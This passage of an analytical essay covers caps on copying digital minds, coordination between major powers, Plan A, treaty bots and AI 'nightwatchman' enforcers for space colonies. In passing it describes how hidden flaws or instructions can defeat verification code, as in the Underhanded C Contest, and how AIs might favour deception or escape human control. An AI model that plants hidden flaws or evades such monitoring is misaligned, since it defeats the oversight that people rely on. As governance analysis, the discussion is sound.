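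China's birth limits did severe harm. Doctors sterilized nearly one in four Chinese women in the early 1980s, Goodkind notes, and some women were forced to have abortions. The number of boys registered at birth for every 100 girls rose from 107 in 1981 to 117 in 2000. South Korea reached the same ratio in 1990 without birth limits, so a preference for sons was also to blame. *Navigating identity*, a study of Chinese women adopted into other families, adds that parents who could not pay the fine could not register a child, who then had no access to healthcare or public school.

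In 2021 China allowed three children per couple and decided to abolish the fines. Births still fell, from 10.62 million that year to 7.92 million in 2025 (Global Times, *China records 7.92 million births in 2025 as birth rate declines*, 2026). The state now subsidises childcare and wants what it calls a "fertility-friendly society" (Reuters, *China aims to stabilise number of new births with policy support*, 2026). By the time the limits ended, they were evidently no longer the main reason families were small.

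### What carries over to software

The administrative problems would probably carry over to copying licences. Officials whose careers depend on meeting a target would still have a reason to misreport, and the rules might again do the most harm to those born in breach of them. An unlicensed mind could hardly report mistreatment if inspectors would then delete it or take away its rights. Licensing might therefore make life worse for some of the minds it was meant to protect, unless the law guaranteed safety to any mind that came forward.

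Licensing copies need not repeat the worst physical harms of birth limits, because a state can refuse a licence without operating on anyone or monitoring anyone's body. A mistaken limit would also be easier to reverse. China cannot quickly make up for decades of low birth rates, but a state that had allowed too few digital minds could permit more copies and have them the same day.

China's experience offers little guidance on whether a cap on copying would hold. Chinese couples came to want fewer children as the country developed, so development reinforced the limits. With software, economic growth could make copies more profitable and increase demand for them. China could tolerate a census that missed a fifth of its small children, but a cap on copying could not survive errors of that size, because hidden copies could multiply far faster than hidden children. Suppose inspectors miss 1 percent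 of all digital minds, and these double every month while the licensed population stays level. If the unlicensed minds can find enough hardware, they will outnumber the licensed ones within seven months.

### Whether licensing violates anyone's rights

Many people regard having children as a right, and Shulman and Bostrom concede that the restrictions they have in mind would violate reproductive liberty if a state applied them to humans today. They respond by imagining humans who could reproduce as easily as software. If people could tip garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes, societies would probably limit how fast anyone could do so, because otherwise a few people would soon bankrupt the welfare system. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would change to stop the rich from winning elections with clones. Shulman and Bostrom argue that where such limits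 would be acceptable for humans with these abilities, similar limits may be acceptable for digital minds.

The analogy answers the charge that licensing discriminates against machines, since the same rule would apply to anyone who could reproduce that fast. It leaves open how fast is too fast and which penalties are fair. Societies would probably impose such a rule, but they could be wrong to do so. China's government thought ordinary human reproduction was fast enough to justify compulsion, and many people think it was wrong.

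A second objection is that giving an illegally made copy less political power than an otherwise identical legal copy seems to punish it for someone else's offence, since it did not choose to be made. Bostrom and Shulman themselves propose a principle of ontogeny non-discrimination, which holds that two minds have the same moral status if they have the same functions and the same conscious experience and differ only in how they came to exist.

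Bostrom and Shulman reply that equal moral status does not always require equal treatment. An illegal copy's interests count as much as anyone's, but there may be overriding practical reasons to limit its political power, to remove the incentive for mass replication and reduce its effects. This argument is more convincing for votes than for other rights. If illegal copies kept their votes, the offender would get what the offence was meant to achieve, and every lawful voter would lose influence. No similar argument would justify denying an illegal copy protection from abuse or the hardware it needs to stay alive.

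It may also matter who did the copying. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies could share responsibility, much as people remain responsible for what they did when they were younger. If someone illegally made a thousand duplicates of themselves, all of them would remember deciding to do it, so it seems less unfair for them to bear some of the penalty. A mind that a company designed from scratch has no such memory, and a fair system would punish the company instead.

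*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, an online essay, also criticises the paper, arguing that rights are the wrong place to start. Ideas such as freedom of reproduction come from creatures whose needs evolved, while designers decide what a digital mind will want. The essay imagines AIs trained only to produce political propaganda, for which losing access to social media might feel like suffocation. By the same reasoning, being refused a licence might torment a mind built to crave copying but not matter to one built without that desire. One of the paper's two authors replied that analogies probably work poorly here, but that reasoning from first principles may be just as prone to error.

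If the essay is right, a licensing authority would have to consider what new minds want as well as how many there are. Bostrom and Shulman already prefer minds whose wishes do not conflict strongly with those of the existing population. Building minds to be content with the rules may look like manipulation, a worry they take seriously when they discuss minds designed to support human privileges. But they point out that programmers must give a new mind some preferences, may have no neutral default, and may reasonably choose the preferences with better consequences.

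## The view that major powers can agree on growth limits

A state that requires licences for copying can still fall behind a neighbour that does not. Some writers therefore want the major powers to limit growth together while each keeps its own government. Assadi treats this as one of three ways to stop competition from deciding the future. The first is a world government, which could ban practices that give an advantage to whoever adopts them but make the world worse. The second is strong multilateral coordination, which could achieve the same through agreements among independent states. The third is a defensive advantage strong enough that each community could ignore its competitors.

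Assadi finds it hard to see how humanity could choose its future without at least one of a world government, coordination or a strong advantage for defenders. If so, an evolutionary future is at least as likely as the failure of all three. Suppose someone puts the chance of no world government at 70 percent, the chance that coordination then fails at 60 percent, and the chance that defenders then lack a strong advantage at 50 percent. They must accept a risk of at least 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21 percent. Assadi does not argue for particular numbers, but thinks that only someone very confident of at least one of the three conditions can dismiss the danger.

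### Why rational powers fail to agree

Agreement without a central authority is common. In one of Assadi's examples, independent networks on the internet follow a shared protocol for routing traffic although nobody can force them to. But a network that abandoned the protocol would cut itself off, while a power would grow faster by abandoning a growth limit. Growth limits are more like peace settlements, and Assadi draws on the political scientist James Fearon's explanation of war to explain why such settlements fail.

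War destroys things that both sides want. If two rational states agreed on who would probably win, they could divide what was in dispute accordingly instead of fighting. They may fail to reach such a deal because each knows things about its own strength that the other does not. The United States, for example, might find it hard to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a surprise attack without revealing details that would make them easier to destroy. Assadi suggests that zero-knowledge proofs might help. These cryptographic methods prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A power might one day use something similar to show that its data centres run no more than the permitted number of minds without disclosing what those minds do.

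Shared information is not enough if neither side can commit to keeping an agreement. Suppose two countries agree that one of them has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and they give it 60 percent of the disputed resources. That country is now stronger than before and can demand more. Assadi mentions a proposal by Jon Hovi and collaborators that countries signing an environmental treaty should deposit large sums in advance as security for keeping it. Deposits could also help enforce a cap on digital minds, but probably only against small violations, since a power that had secretly created many more minds could easily afford to lose the money.

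Agreement would also be easier if the parties' goals were more alike. People value extra wealth less as they grow richer, so a very rich world might have less to fight over. Assadi points out that this depends on human psychology, which could change. A mind that wants as many copies of itself as possible never has enough, and a replication race favours such minds. Moral and political disagreements might also shrink, perhaps because many rest on factual questions that research can settle, or because people who reflect carefully end up with similar values. But a replication race could be over in months, leaving little time for values to converge.

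### Treaty bots

Treaty bots could supply the missing commitment. Bostrom and Shulman describe them as able to enforce terms that require too much judgment for an ordinary contract. A population cap would have such terms, because someone has to decide what counts as a separate mind. Bostrom and Shulman think many treaty bots would need at least human-level general intelligence.

Two rivals could build the treaty bot together and make it transparent to both, but this fails if one of them cannot detect a subtle flaw or hidden instruction that the other has slipped in. Alternatively, the less advanced party could design the bot and the more advanced party could inspect it before accepting it. This keeps the party with more skill at hiding things from writing any of the code, but it fails if the weaker party cannot build a good enough bot. A wide gap in skill could defeat both methods, so treaty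 bots look most promising between rivals of similar skill. Rivals who expect a gap to open would have to build their bot before it does.

Hidden flaws can be very hard to find. Assadi describes the Underhanded C Contest, in which entrants write code that looks harmless to expert readers but secretly misbehaves. The 2015 contest, run in partnership with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, was set in a scenario where two countries had agreed to dismantle warheads. The program had to compare measurements of each object with those of a trusted reference object and report only "yes" or "no", so that no secrets leaked. The winning entry changed how many bytes of data the program analysed, so an object with very little fissile material could pass as a warhead. A country could have used this trick to get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. A stricter programming language might have blocked the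 trick, though the parties could still misinterpret code they had written together.

A treaty bot would be much harder to check than a short program. Some futurist writers expect advanced AIs to cooperate almost perfectly by showing one another their code. Assadi doubts this because, if such systems resemble today's neural networks, they may find their own code about as hard to understand and modify as we find our brains. They might redesign themselves to be more transparent, but Assadi thinks it is too early to be confident that technology will favour openness over deception.

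Even a perfect treaty bot only enforces terms that the parties have already accepted. Bostrom and Shulman are less sure how far AI can help the parties reach an agreement. It could correct biased reasoning, such as a military rival's overestimate of its own strength, and settle factual disputes about breaches. But the ability to make binding commitments also makes threats more credible. If two powers each irrevocably instruct their bots to accept no less than 60 percent of the resources, they cannot reach a deal, even though both would have preferred half to nothing.

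### Deals struck before anyone knows who will win

The best time to agree on shares may be while the race is still open. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that a power may value a guaranteed 20 percent of the future more than a 20 percent chance of controlling all of it. Someone who cared only about the average result would be indifferent between the two, but a government that fears ending up with nothing should take the guarantee.

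Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives a numerical example in which the United States and China race for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the winner can take almost everything. The winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser keeps 1. Both powers have logarithmic utility, u(r) = log₁₀(r), so each tenfold increase in resources adds 1 to a power's utility. Winning is worth 4 and losing is worth 0. A power with probability p of winning therefore values the race at 4p, the same as a guaranteed 10^(4p) units.

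At even odds, each power values the race the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would be far better off with 5,000 each. A power with a 20 percent chance of winning values the race at about 6 units, far less than the 2,000 it would get from a guaranteed 20 percent share. The table shows how the range of deals both powers would accept shrinks as one pulls ahead.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the other power would accept | Left to bargain over |
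|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 90% | 40% | 0.03% | 60.2% |
| 95% | 63% | 0.02% | 36.9% |
| 99% | 91% | 0.01% | 8.8% |

Waiting therefore has a downside even for a power that might benefit from it. Suppose the odds are even today, and both powers know that in a year one of them will have a 90 percent chance of winning. The amount left to bargain over will fall from 98 percent of the total to 60 percent, whichever power gains the advantage. A power that already leads would gain some leverage by waiting, but the trailing power would still benefit from offering it better terms to sign now.

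The result depends on how much the powers dislike risk. A government that valued resources in direct proportion to their amount, as a maximizer might, would gain nothing from swapping an even chance of everything for a guaranteed half. The model also assumes that both powers agree on the odds. If each thought it had a 95 percent chance of winning, each would demand at least 63 percent of the resources, and no division could satisfy both.

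Once everyone knows who has won, the winner no longer has a selfish reason to share. An agreement made while the odds were even must therefore still hold when one party could break it and take almost everything, with little fear of sanctions or a bad reputation. Forethought considers several ways to bind that party. Each power could give AI systems the authority to punish a breach, even when doing so no longer served that power's interests. The powers could also build a neutral, AI-controlled military together, or merge so many functions that they depended on each other, as European Union members did with trade and competition policy.

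Forethought's proposal comes closest to a cap. It suggests that the powers grow in proportion and retaliate against small violations, so that neither gets far enough ahead to win. This works only if each can observe the other's growth, no single violation is decisive and both care enough about the future. It might also help if both stayed vulnerable. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear weapons for this reason, since a country that cannot shield itself has less to gain from breaking an agreement. Digital minds make proportional growth harder to maintain, because a power with spare hardware could multiply its workforce in days. Forethought concedes that a power might secretly amass the technology it needed to break away, but is still more hopeful than not that such a deal is possible.

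Two commenters on finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a forum summary of the paper, would prefer a different kind of deal. One fears that two separate powers in space would threaten each other and burn the cosmic commons. This commenter would prefer a single superintelligence that both powers build and influence, which would be very close to a singleton. The other would rather the two powers agree not to build superintelligence until there is a broad consensus on how to do it safely.

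### Plan A

The most detailed recent design for a joint limit is Plan A, a scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. The project recommends the plan but does not predict that it will happen. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten essay by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, explains how Plan A would limit computing, capability and growth. The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make. They would move all but an estimated 1.5 percent of existing chips into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect. They would also set a ceiling on AI capability, raise it together, and pause in the mid-2030s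 at about the level of the best human experts.

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) summarises an interview in which Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project describes a plan for nations to cap growth at one doubling a year by limiting total computing and trading the right to use it. Each country would regulate its own companies and the others would verify what it did, with no global regulator. The limit on growth is meant to prevent a new arms race. If the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent, Alexander writes, America would be about nine times as big after ten years and could easily crush China.

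If the agreement broke down, the parties would destroy the computing power they had added since signing it. To make this possible without a war, each could give its rival a kill switch or build its new data centres in a third country, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* adds that American chips would need encrypted messages from China to keep running.

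The "dry tinder" is the hardware and banned software methods that pile up while the limit holds. A defector could use them to advance much faster than anyone could have before the agreement. Forethought notes that this hardly matters to someone who already thinks an unrestrained race would almost certainly kill everyone, but it matters a great deal to someone who puts that risk at 10 percent. Digital minds would make the problem worse. If a treaty limited the number of minds but not the hardware, a power with enough idle computers could fill them with copies before its rivals could respond. A population cap therefore seems to need a limit on hardware as well.

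*AI 2040* also leaves much of the politics open. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan details monitoring and the mutual destruction of computing power but lacks decision procedures. This is a serious gap, because someone must decide how much to raise the ceiling. If both powers have to consent, the more cautious one can keep the ceiling low until the other leaves the agreement. MacAskill (2026), in *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention*, suggests one forum for such questions. Nations that verifiably paused AI development could send delegates to draft treaties on AI, space resources and the rights of digital minds.

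Alexander thinks China would accept Plan A partly because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, sees this as an obstacle, because China would be attracted by access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. If a deal preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment.

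By Forethought's arithmetic, a leader with a 90 percent chance of winning should still accept an even split. The case for sharing is stronger if winning is itself dangerous, and Kokotajlo thinks people would more likely than not lose control of their AIs under current race conditions. If the same leader had only an even chance of controlling what it built, and would be left with 1 unit if it failed, the race would be worth about 63 units out of 10,000 to it. Friedman's objection is therefore strongest if Washington feels nearly certain of winning safely, or values its lead for its own sake. Governments often do value such leads, which may be one reason the people proposing the plan put the probability of anything like it at only 5 to 20 percent.

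Alexander expects any agreement like Plan A to fall apart if it goes on too long, as arms control treaties have done. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, ran into trouble over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. Plan A would therefore last about a decade, until people could trust AIs with final decisions such as whether to launch nuclear weapons. A lasting cap on copying would depend on what governments and those AIs agreed afterwards.

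### A halt and a deterrent

A stricter alternative is to prevent the development of superintelligence until developers can build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes the full text of an example agreement to do this. An international body would help the parties coordinate, but key members such as the United States and China would do most of the verification, using their existing intelligence services. The paper acknowledges that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections might leak sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would bear costs, but it argues that racing to build superintelligence is more dangerous.

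Plan A raises its ceiling over time, while the draft agreement would hold development back for as long as safety required. This difference would also matter for a cap on copying. A rising cap reduces the temptation to cheat because each party can expect a higher limit later, but it also lets parties accumulate hardware that a later defector could use. A fixed cap leaves less for a defector to exploit, though the parties may grow impatient with it.

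Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) would rely on deterrence among sovereign states. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, rivals would use preventive sabotage against any state that made an aggressive bid for dominance. This could discourage one power from suddenly outgrowing the rest. It would not stop a replication race in which all the powers copied minds at the same pace, because wages could then fall to subsistence without any power becoming dominant.

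### What a cap should count

None of these designs limits population directly. They limit computing power, capability or bids for dominance, and each has a different effect on the number of minds. For computing power the relation is simple:

N = C / c

A treaty that fixes total computing power still lets the number of digital minds grow if each mind comes to need less of it. Suppose the parties freeze the world's computing power at a level that can run 10 million minds at once, and better software halves the requirement per mind every year. After ten years, the same computers could run about 10 billion minds, even if every party complied. To keep the number at 10 million, the parties would have to scrap half of their remaining hardware every year, leaving less than a thousandth of it after ten years.

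Cheaper chips do not loosen a cap on total computing power, but they make the cap less expensive to exceed. A cap on spending would loosen whenever chips got cheaper or software improved, so it would control population less well than a cap on computing power.

Alexander recognises a version of this problem in Plan A. Chips and algorithms improve every year, and an AI that needs a city-sized data centre today may later need only a university's computers. Anyone could then hide a few machines powerful enough to matter, and agreements between parties who do not trust each other would become impossible. He thinks governments could easily slow this progress but might need authoritarian methods to stop it.

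A capability ceiling does not limit the number of AIs. Plan A's scenario involves millions to billions of AIs as capable as top human experts, all under the ceiling. Rodriguez and Cox report that this population would double once or twice a year while the economy doubled at most once. If the population doubled twice a year for five years and the economy doubled once a year, output per AI would fall to 1/32 of its starting level. This would not matter if the AIs were tools whose income went to people, which is the assumption behind the plan's dividend for citizens. But if they were digital minds who had to live on their earnings, Plan A would reproduce Bostrom's population problem at a slower pace.

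Counting minds directly would avoid these side effects, but hardware is easier to inspect, so a workable treaty would probably limit hardware and tighten the limit as software improved. To do this, the parties would need to know how efficient each other's software was. Plan A would help, since it requires frontier developers to publish how they train their AIs. But a power could still effectively double its quota by secretly finding a way to run twice as many minds on the same chips.

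### Whether fixed shares freeze inequality

An agreement to grow in proportion would also fix countries' relative positions. If one country starts with an income of 100 and another with an income of 1, and both double every year, they will have 102,400 and 1,024 after ten years. The poorer country will be about ten times as rich as the richer one was at the start, but it will still have only a hundredth of its neighbour's income and perhaps of its influence. A cap with fixed shares would therefore prevent poor countries from catching up, which they can now hope to do. In an interview published by 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo remarks that many countries are growing faster than the United States.

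Defenders of early deals can reply that the alternative is likely to be more unequal. If the race continues until someone wins, the winner may take nearly everything, and later negotiation would give the losers little. Forethought argues that a deal between two powers would at least leave two different systems, so people could compare them and perhaps move from one to the other. This is a good argument for the second-strongest power, but a weaker one for countries excluded from the negotiations.

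The powers could be generous to such countries. In Forethought's example, each of two evenly matched powers would accept as little as 1 percent of future resources to avoid the race. They could keep 5 percent each, give the other 90 percent to the rest of the world, and still be much better off by their own standards than if they had raced. But the bargain does not oblige them to do this. Alexander describes the other countries in Plan A as observers who do not really vote and follow the rules in exchange for a share of the wealth.

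Bostrom and Shulman think everyone should get at least a fantastically good life and, with a little less confidence, at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe. These minimums would still allow enormous inequality. Cap-and-trade could do more to reduce it if countries received initial permits according to their population instead of the computing power they already own. Poor countries could then sell permits they did not need, as Boulding imagined parents doing with birth permits. The leading powers would probably resist, because they would have to buy rights they now have for free.

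The shares could also be provisional. Forethought mentions the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after thirty years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources were. But parties that expect to renegotiate may race to be stronger when the time comes. Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting on the forum summary, asks whether the parties could fix only general principles of exchange and leave wiser successors to interpret them fairly. That would make it easier to correct an unjust division, but a power that feared losing the race might not accept a promise whose content the winner could help decide.

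Equal shares might not stay equal either. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for part of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with high inflation and knew little about stocks, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. To prevent this, Forethought suggests limiting how much of a future claim anyone may trade away early, perhaps to 10 percent. If the major powers granted a poor country a share of the cosmic commons, the same rule could stop it from selling that share before anyone knew what it was worth.

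## The view that colonization rules can be enforced from within each colony

Growth limits between powers on Earth depend on each side seeing what the other does and responding within days or months. This is impossible between stars, because even the nearest star to the Sun is more than four light-years away, and news of a breach there would take over four years to reach Earth. To address this problem, Forethought published a proposal in August 2026 to send an enforcer with the colonists.

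### Why punishment from afar comes too late

Suppose a colony 1,000 light-years away breaks a limit on expansion by launching probes directly away from Earth at 90 percent of the speed of light. The news reaches Earth after 1,000 years, when the probes are 1,900 light-years away. A fleet sent from Earth at the same speed would never catch them. At 99 percent of the speed of light, it would need about 21,000 years, and by then the probes could have seeded colonies along nearly 20,000 light-years of their route.

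It is also unclear who would send the fleet. Forethought expects each neighbour to stay out of the matter and strengthen its own defences, because punishing an offender would be difficult and use many resources. A defensive advantage makes punishment harder still, since the defences that protect peaceful colonies from conquest also protect rule-breakers.

Delay undermines trade as well. In Forethought's example, Earl, on Earth, agrees to devote some resources to "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. In return, Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, agrees to run copies of Earl. From a distance, a computer full of hedonium probably looks much like one running copies of Earl, so Earl can't easily check whether Andy is complying. If Andy cheats from the start, Earl may keep his side of the bargain for two million years before he finds out. Warning Andy's other trading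 partners could take even longer.

The usual defence against a cheat is tit for tat, which means cooperating until the other side stops. Suppose the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma recur every year. A cheat then gains 1 point a year until the partner finds out and loses 1 point a year ever after. If the cheat discounts the future by 1 percent a year, the first 70 years matter as much as all later years together, so cheating is worthwhile if it stays hidden for longer than that. If nobody would notice for two million years, Andy would be honest only with a discount rate below about 0.000035 percent a year.

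Some offences might destroy everyone who could punish them. Forethought cites an estimate of about a 25 percent chance that very advanced technology could be used to trigger vacuum decay, a bubble of destruction that would expand at the speed of light. A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* objects that colonists could defend themselves against most supposed galaxy-wide disasters, and that the rest depend on shaky physics. If the commenter is right, the main reasons for enforcement are wasteful races and the risk that colonies could create enormous suffering behind impregnable defences.

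Forethought thinks that some colony will eventually go wrong, because there would be so many, all slowly drifting from their parent cultures. If each of ten million colonies had an independent one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, the chance that none did would be about 1 in 22,000.

### A nightwatchman on every probe

Forethought proposes that each colony have a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that would enforce a universal code. The code would require colonists to respect property rights and forbid them to destroy the universe or create astronomical amounts of suffering. Forethought developed the proposal from a passing remark in the space supplement to *AI 2040*. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which enforces contracts, protects property, defends its people and does nothing else.

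Under this plan, no probe capable of starting a race would leave the solar system until people had agreed on the code and designed its enforcer. Ideally, they would wait until technology was close to its limits, when designers would know which dangers to guard against. Slow probes, and probes that cannot replicate, could leave earlier. Sending the enforcers later would be unwise, because a rogue colony might outrun or overpower them.

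A reader commenting on Forethought's essay suggests using the wait for experiments. Humanity would increase everyone's resources tenfold, see what went wrong, and repeat. The reader estimates that after the first two steps, about seven more would give people their full share of the Sun's output.

Once a probe has founded a colony, its nightwatchman must remain the strongest power there. To do so, it might have to monitor industrial growth and check that every new superintelligence is either loyal to it or unable to interfere. It would inspect how colonists used computers and other resources, and it would let no probe leave without a copy of the nightwatchman aboard.

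It would also stop launches that broke the rules against racing. Forethought does not specify these rules, but a speed limit is an obvious candidate. The table shows how much time extra speed saves on a journey of 100 light-years, ignoring the time and fuel needed to slow down.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Flight time | Energy per kilogram, relative to half light speed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 years | 1 |
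| 90% | 111 years | 8 |
| 99% | 101 years | 39 |
| 99.9% | 100.1 years | 138 |

Over 100 light years, a probe at 99.9 percent of light speed arrives 11 years before one at 90 percent and takes more than 16 times as much energy. In a race, those 11 years could decide who gets the star. If every nightwatchman enforced a limit of 90 percent, rivals would keep roughly the same chances and save the energy. A colony could still waste resources by launching far too many probes, so the code would probably also have to limit the share of a star system's wealth spent on launches.

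Nightwatchmen could also enforce voluntary contracts. One in Andromeda could check that Andy was running the promised copies, so Earl would not have to rely on Andy's patience. Forethought suggests, more tentatively, that nightwatchmen might collect taxes for public goods such as research or defence against aliens. It leaves open who should own which stars.

Legitimate authorities could update the code, for example after a vote to add a prohibition, but distance would make this slow. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so ballots from the far side could take 100,000 years to arrive, and the result would take as long to get back. Because the universe is expanding, the most distant settlements would eventually receive no messages.

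The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once colonists had settled every reachable star and the galaxies had lost contact, because a disaster in one galaxy could no longer spread to the others. Forethought notes that most of the lives ever lived might come after the switch-off, in which case only a small fraction of people would have lived under surveillance. But nothing would then stop a galaxy's inhabitants from creating suffering there.

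### Permanent rules, shared flaws and surveillance

Forethought admits that its plan could make bad rules permanent. A code that is too broad or too hard to change may block moral progress, but someone will evade or rewrite one that is too narrow or too easy to change. Forethought replies that people should settle any final version only after careful reflection, and that this may be close to the least permanence that can still prevent a catastrophe. A wise AI that made every important decision in each star system would leave much less freedom than this plan.

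That comparison is fair, but careful people can still write a terrible code. In 1700, many governments would have counted slaves as property for a nightwatchman to protect. A code that treated digital minds as property could repeat the mistake on a far larger scale, with no chance of a successful revolt.

Another danger is that identical nightwatchmen would share any flaw, and each would hold decisive power over its colony. Engineers could build several designs to enforce the same code, but adding designs makes it more likely that at least one is faulty. Suppose each design has an independent 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw. A single design carries a 1 percent chance of losing control of every colony. Ten designs that each guard a tenth of the colonies carry a 9.6 percent chance of losing at least a tenth, but almost no chance of losing them all.

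Using ten different nightwatchman designs across the colonies is safer than using one if a failure would harm only the colony where it happened, but a single design is safer against vacuum decay, because one failure anywhere would destroy everything. Two different nightwatchmen in each colony, either of which could veto a launch, might help in both cases, provided they did not fight each other.

Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all colonies and the whole future, to be far below one. With a million settled star systems in each of a billion galaxies, even a failure rate of one in a quadrillion would mean one failure on average. Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and formally verified software could eventually make nightwatchmen reliable enough, though it concedes that perfect reliability is not achievable today. The rules against racing could still work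 with more failures, because a rogue colony deep inside settled territory would be surrounded by well-defended neighbours. A failure would therefore matter mainly near the frontier.

A nightwatchman would need extensive surveillance to notice any attempt to build a superweapon, launch a spacecraft or disable its monitoring. This could mean watching every large industrial site in the system. Forethought would keep enforcement narrow and let colonists govern themselves in everything else. Monitoring could miss some tax evasion, as long as it was extremely thorough in detecting attempts to cause vacuum decay.

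Forethought would not trust any present government with such power, because tools for catching terrorists can also be used to find dissidents. It would probably oppose its own plan without a strong guarantee that nightwatchmen would enforce the code and nothing more. This condition is sensible but hard to meet. A mathematical proof can show that software matches its specification, but someone must first define "astronomical suffering" precisely enough for a machine to apply, and in terms that will still make sense to colonists a million years later.

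### Whether this is a singleton without a capital

Enforcers that share one code and hold decisive power everywhere look very much like a singleton. They prevent any threat to their own supremacy, control who may leave each star system and perhaps collect taxes. They come close to meeting Bostrom's strict definition of a singleton and clearly meet his broad one, which includes even a self-enforcing moral code. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a forum essay that proposes a similar AI for Earth, calls its design a "singleton night watchman".

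The plan also resembles Bostrom's suggestion that a singleton give every colonizer a lasting desire to obey its laws. Forethought would instead put that loyalty into a separate machine and let the colonists want whatever they like. This would give the colonists more freedom, although they would be no more able to change the rules.

Because there is no capital, no one could seize a central government and rule the galaxy from it, which removes one danger of a singleton. Updates partly bring that danger back, because anyone who could issue or forge a valid update would command every nightwatchman that received it. Without updates, the founders' decisions would bind everyone until the switch-off. The arrangement is best understood as a singleton for a few purposes, with a legislature that makes most of its rules before the first launch.

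### Holding back the first launch

Nightwatchmen cannot enforce the delay in colonization, because it has to come before they are in place. The forum essay's AI for Earth would fill this gap by keeping the peace between states and stopping anyone who tried to colonize space too early. The essay argues that early claims would be illegitimate, comparing them to an imaginary treaty of 1700 in which the other major powers gave England the rest of the Milky Way in exchange for parts of Canada. The signatories could not have spoken for later generations and would not have understood what they were giving away.

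If the United States and China did not trust a joint system, each could build its own and the two could oversee each other. One commenter points out that war is now the last resort when negotiations fail, so if war were banned, whatever replaced it would be very important. On Earth, states could fall back on existing property rights, but nobody has such rights in unclaimed space. The powers might therefore have to settle some of the hardest questions before building the AI, although the essay's aim is to postpone them.

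80,000 Hours' *Space governance* says that seriously delaying space expansion may require more international agreement than is feasible, because companies can profit from a growing industry and governments fear that an adversary will dominate space. It says that deciding in advance how to allocate property and settle disputes seems more promising.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests, as a modest start, that any new space law could include a clause allowing travel beyond the solar system only by international agreement, or only for verified scientific purposes. Other limits could take effect once the space economy reached, say, 1 percent of the size of Earth's. Such a clause might meet little resistance now, because few space law negotiators expect rapid expansion in the next few decades. Once they do expect it, they may have only a few years left to agree.

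Existing law does not limit the pace of expansion. The main agreement, the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, bars states from claiming sovereignty over the Moon or other celestial bodies, stationing nuclear weapons in space, or building military bases on celestial bodies. Otherwise all states are free to explore and use space, and no clause restricts the number, speed or self-replication of probes. Any party can withdraw on a year's notice.

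Some of the treaty's provisions could still support launch controls. Governments must authorize and continually supervise their companies' activities in space, so they could refuse to license a probe that lacked a nightwatchman. Parties must also open their stations on the Moon and other celestial bodies to one another's representatives, on a reciprocal basis. A state that expects to cause harmful interference must consult the others first, but they cannot veto its plans.

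Common Wealth's *Star Wars* describes a dispute among lawyers over whether the ban on claims applies only to states or to everyone, and whether it covers resources that someone has already extracted. The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles promoted by the United States, take the permissive side, affirming that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation" (quoted in Astralytical's *The Rise of the Artemis Accords, The Decline of the Moon Treaty*). The Belfer Center's *Governing Outer Space* (2025) concludes that human activity in space is outpacing the rules, while cooperation has withered since the original space race.

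States have already tried a stricter treaty. The United Nations' *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979), or Moon Agreement, has only 17 parties. McGill University's *The Moon Agreement* explains that it treats the resources of the Moon and the rest of the solar system as the common heritage of mankind. The parties promised to create an international regime to govern the use of these resources when such use was about to become feasible, and to share the benefits equitably.

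The United States and the Soviet Union both rejected the Moon Agreement. An American memo from 1971 suggests they had supported an early draft mainly as a "time consumer" for the United Nations space committee. Finnigan (2023) adds that countries with space-mining companies dislike this top-down approach because it could hold back the industry and setting up the regime could delay missions for years. Saudi Arabia gave notice of its withdrawal from the Moon Agreement in January 2023, less than six months after signing the Artemis Accords. By July 2026 the Accords had 70 signatories, according to *Serbia and Mauritius joined the Artemis Agreements* (2026).

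This suggests that a launch delay would be hard to achieve, since it would also require leading powers to wait while others helped write the rules. The comparison is imperfect because no company yet expects to profit from another star, which is a further reason to agree on interstellar rules early.

Bostrom and Shulman want to supplement the Outer Space Treaty because of a danger within the solar system. Most of its resources lie beyond Earth, where existing borders and property rights offer no stable framework. They think a power seeking dominance may be more likely to race to outgrow its rivals than to start a damaging war. Once it had outgrown them, it could coerce them easily. New rules should reduce the risk of conflict over space resources and the temptation to develop unsafe AI to get them.

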